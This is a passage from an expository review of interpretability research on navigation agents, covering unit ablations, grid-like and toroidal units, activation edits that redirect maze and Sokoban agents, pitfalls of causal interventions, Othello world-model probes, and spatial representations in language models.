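Lin and colleagues ranked the units in their shift-register agent's first output layer by spatial information, then shuffled the outgoing weights of 32 of them, which changed the units' effects but not their activity. Shuffling the weights of the 32 least informative units did no harm, and the agent still reached the reward every time, in 1,065 frames on average. Shuffling those of the 32 most informative units reduced the success rate by 4.9% and lengthened the average path to 2,794 frames.

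Path length is a more sensitive measure here than success. At eight frames per action, the average path grew from about 133 actions to about 349. The agent can take up to 900 actions, so it has time to find the reward even if it wanders. The informative units would therefore seem hardly to matter if success were the only measure.

However, the comparison does not separate spatial tuning from overall activity, because Lin and colleagues measured spatial information in bits per time step, which increases with a unit's activity. A silent unit scores zero, and scrambling its weights has no effect. Scrambling the least informative units may therefore have been harmless because they were rarely active. Comparing units with similar average activity but different spatial selectivity would show whether spatial tuning itself explains the difference.

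### Tracking position without grid-like units

Many neuroscientists think grid cells support path integration, so the name "grid-like" suggests that units described this way do too. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) tested this in a network like the one Sorscher and colleagues had studied. They trained the network, which had 4,096 recurrent units, to track position in three environments with supervised place-cell targets and no reward.

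The researchers grouped the units by their activity and found 604 that worked together, most of them with striped activity maps. Their combined activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Repeating patterns can produce this shape because moving far enough in either of two directions returns the activity to its starting point. Only 56 of these units were also among the 604 with the highest grid scores, fewer than the about 89 expected by chance.

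Schøyen and colleagues then removed units by setting all their incoming weights to zero. Removing units with high grid scores increased the position error about as much as removing units at random. Removing striped units increased it much faster. After 200 striped units had been removed, about 5% of the layer, the torus had broken down and the network had almost entirely lost its ability to track position.

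After the grid-like units were removed, the error stayed almost constant over the 20 steps of a path. Damage to path integration should have made it grow with each step, because mistakes in adding up movements accumulate. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that the units instead help convert the network's internal position into the place-cell targets. This would fit Sorscher and colleagues' theory, in which the targets determine the lattice.

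Pettersen and colleagues' network, which developed place-like units, also tracks position without grid-like units. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* points out that this does not rule out a role for grid cells in animals, since other cells may be able to do the same job. But it means that a unit's resemblance to a grid cell is poor evidence of what the unit does in a network.

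### Edits that redirect an agent

A targeted edit can test what information the units contribute. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that other researchers had trained with PPO to reach cheese in computer-generated mazes. The agent sees the whole maze from above. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 × 5 squares in the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner.

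About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the image. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the cheese's location. Because the image shows the cheese, its location was bound to be present somewhere in the network. The important question was whether the agent used these channels.

To test this, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the activity of the 11 channels with their activity in another. They then checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

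The 11% measures how much the swap disturbs the agent even when the cheese's location stays the same, so the channels must also affect behaviour in other ways. The higher figure did not need to approach 100%, because the same first step is often right for two different cheese locations. The difference between the two figures is good evidence that these channels influence the agent mainly through information about the cheese's location.

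Mini and colleagues also redirected the agent by setting one activation out of 32,768, a single point in one of the 11 channels, to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the agent's usual route to the top right corner.

To measure the effect, they calculated the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the direct path to the chosen square, using a geometric mean so that long and short paths were comparable. Across all squares in 13 × 13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so the network must have other ways of responding to the cheese.

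Some edits worked in only one direction. The researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were not there. Adding the change a second time did not make the agent more likely to go. This activity seems to indicate where the cheese is rather than control how strongly the agent pursues it.

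Some agents also encode planned routes that researchers can edit. The Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* learned from reward to push four boxes onto four targets. A linear decoder could predict the agent's steps onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. The decoded directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. In some cases, the agent's activity first showed an appealing but blocked route, then a longer one that worked.

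By altering these codes, the researchers could then make the agent form and carry out plans they had chosen. This supports all three claims for the same information. However, the agent's recurrent memory has a separate set of units for each square of the board, so its designers had built in part of the spatial arrangement. An ordinary LSTM has no such arrangement, so finding and editing a route in one would probably be harder.

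### What disruption can hide or create

Damaging a unit may have no effect because other units contain the same information. Suppose two units in the small maze's agent both encode the goal's column, and the next layer uses whichever is more active. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, but silencing both deprives the agent of information about the goal's column. A researcher who tested units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent does not need this information.

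Such redundancy occurs in the maze-solving network, where 11 channels tracked the cheese and there were probably more. Redundancy also limits what can be concluded from Luo and colleagues' exclusion analysis of object-recognition networks, where decoding still worked after many tuned units were excluded. Schøyen and colleagues removed units in progressively larger groups, which makes it less likely that a few redundant units will hide the function of those removed.

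Disruption can also do harm by putting a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. In the two-unit network described earlier, one unit encodes the agent's column and the other its row. If the agent is at (1,3) and a researcher replaces the column unit's activity with the activity it has when the agent is at (3,1), both values are normal, but together they encode (3,3), which is inside the inner wall. The agent has never been there, so its next action reveals little about how it normally uses the column unit.

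Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose all the normal activity patterns of two units lie within a circle of radius r. One pattern is (r, 0) and another is (0, r), measured from the centre. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

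√(r² + r²) = r√2

or about 1.41r, which is outside the circle. If a researcher tries enough combinations, swapping values between units will produce abnormal patterns for any set of normal patterns except a rectangular block aligned with the units. The open cells of the small maze would form such a block if the inner wall were not there.

Abnormal patterns are not always a problem. If the next layer multiplies the activity h by a table of weights W, then any change v for which Wv = 0 has no effect on the result:

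W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

But editing an agent's activity can create an abnormal pattern, which can activate connections that normally play no part in the behaviour. The agent might then do exactly what the researcher predicted for a reason unrelated to how it normally works, so even a successful edit is not conclusive. Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods all moved activity away from its normal range. They found that an added training objective could keep the edited activity closer to that range, which they describe as a first step.

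Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's noise could easily have produced abnormal activity, which makes the catastrophic effect of disturbing single units in the aiming task hard to interpret. Mini and colleagues chose the strength of their single-activation edit by trying a range of values on one maze, so that edit may also have produced abnormal activity. Their swaps between mazes are more convincing, because the activity they put into the 11 channels came from real mazes and they compared these swaps with ones that kept the cheese in the same place.

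### A decoder that looks in the wrong frame

A decoder's failure to find information is only weak evidence that the information is absent. The clearest example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture each other's discs by surrounding them in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of legal moves. It learned to predict legal next moves without receiving the rules, a picture of the board or any reward for winning.

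Li and colleagues tried to decode from a trained network whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear decoders were wrong at least 20% of the time, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear decoders reduced the error to 1.7% on the trained network but barely reduced it on the untrained one. They concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

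Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the choice of labels had limited the accuracy of linear decoders. Accuracy rose from about 75% with colour labels to 99.5% when they trained the decoders to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

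c = m × t

A linear decoder can compute a weighted sum of m and t, but not their product. If it treats "mine" as black, it labels discs correctly on black's turns and incorrectly on white's. It can still recognise empty squares, which are the same under both sets of labels. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a decoder that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to what the linear decoders achieved.

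Researchers have since repeated the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also decoded "mine" and "yours" with 99.5% accuracy, and found that a linear decoder worked even on a one-layer network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found evidence of the board's layout in all of them.

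The Othello network also uses this information. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the decoder's direction for "mine" to the network's activity, and compared the network's predicted moves with the moves legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Changing a disc to "empty" reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Earlier edits by Li and colleagues had worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

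From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the decoders got every square right, so it does not always have to reconstruct the whole board first. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a simpler rule may often be enough. Edits to the board still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the network uses several methods together.

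The same difficulty can arise in navigation. Suppose an agent's activity encodes that the goal is *a* cells ahead and *l* cells to the left, and separately encodes its heading *θ*. The goal's distance to the east is *a* cos *θ* − *l* sin *θ*. Computing this requires multiplying the encoded distances by functions of the heading, so a linear decoder for compass coordinates could fail even though the activity contains all the necessary information. When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position-prediction objective, their linear decoder's accuracy fell to chance. This ruled out a linear code for the coordinates they tested, but not every code for position. Trying several reference frames is a better check than using a more powerful decoder, which might do the conversion itself.

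### Language models in grid worlds

The same questions apply to the internal maps of language models, which are now being used as navigation agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The researchers recorded its activity before it began to reason, at three markers at the end of the prompt, and again after it finished, at the same kind of markers.

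Across grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, a nonlinear decoder identified the contents of about 70% of cells before reasoning, compared with 39% for the linear decoder on 11 × 11 grids. The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but they also marked neighbouring cells and showed the walls poorly. Even in the largest grids, the decoder's best guess for the position of the agent or the goal was less than two cells off on average.

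After reasoning, the accuracy of decoding the grid fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. The model may have replaced some information about the grid with information about what to do next, so having less information about the map doesn't necessarily make it worse at navigating.

The researchers then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves matched. About 87% were best on the true grid, so the decoded map predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the true grid did. The researchers think this is partly because they reduced each blurred location to a single cell.

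The model's mistakes are more informative. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% were right on the decoded map, as we would expect if the model sometimes acted on an inaccurate map. But some of these matches will be due to chance, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal. We could estimate how many by comparing the moves with equally blurred maps that have errors in random places.

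Editing the model's activity gave little evidence that its moves depend on the map the decoder found at the markers. Replacing activity there in a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Replacing activity in all layers at once changed it only when done at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer. A transformer can refer back to the grid in its prompt, so it may not need the map at the markers. The information could also be spread across layers, in which case a single-layer edit would miss it, so the experiment leaves the question open.

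*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence that smaller language models use the spatial information found in them, though it describes the link to the models' answers as weak. The researchers gave versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B three kinds of written problem: working out objects' relative positions, tracking a heading through a series of turns, and following instructions to find a final position. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

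In the instruction-tuned models, linear decoders recovered information about relative and final positions best in the middle layers, where they accounted for up to about 40% of the variation, and much less well near the output. In the final-position task, replacing middle-layer activity with activity from another problem shifted the answers towards that problem's position, but the same edits near the output had little effect. Removing the features most strongly linked to position reduced accuracy on this task by 14.5%, while removing non-spatial features made almost no difference.

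An and colleagues also report a 29% fall in accuracy on the heading task, but this is weak evidence. The best accuracy on that task was 28%, close to chance, and the decoders found essentially no information about heading in any layer. The 29% must be a relative fall, because accuracy could not drop 29 percentage points from 28%.

Spatial information fades near the output, which they take as a sign that the models do not integrate it well into their answers. It could also fade because a model no longer needs a position once it has used it to choose an answer. The low accuracy on many of the problems is better evidence that the models often fail to use spatial information reliably.

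None of these results shows what reward contributes. GPT-OSS-20B had already learned from large amounts of text, which includes directions, coordinates and descriptions of places. The researchers did not train it on their grids, so its map-like activity could come from predicting text, from later training with reward, or from both. An and colleagues decoded final positions more accurately from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B than from the base version, with the share of variation explained rising from about 17% to 40% in English. But instruction tuning can combine written examples with reward, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reward. A clearer test would use reward to train one copy of a pretrained model to navigate, train another copy to imitate the same routes, and apply the same decoders and edits to both copies and the original.
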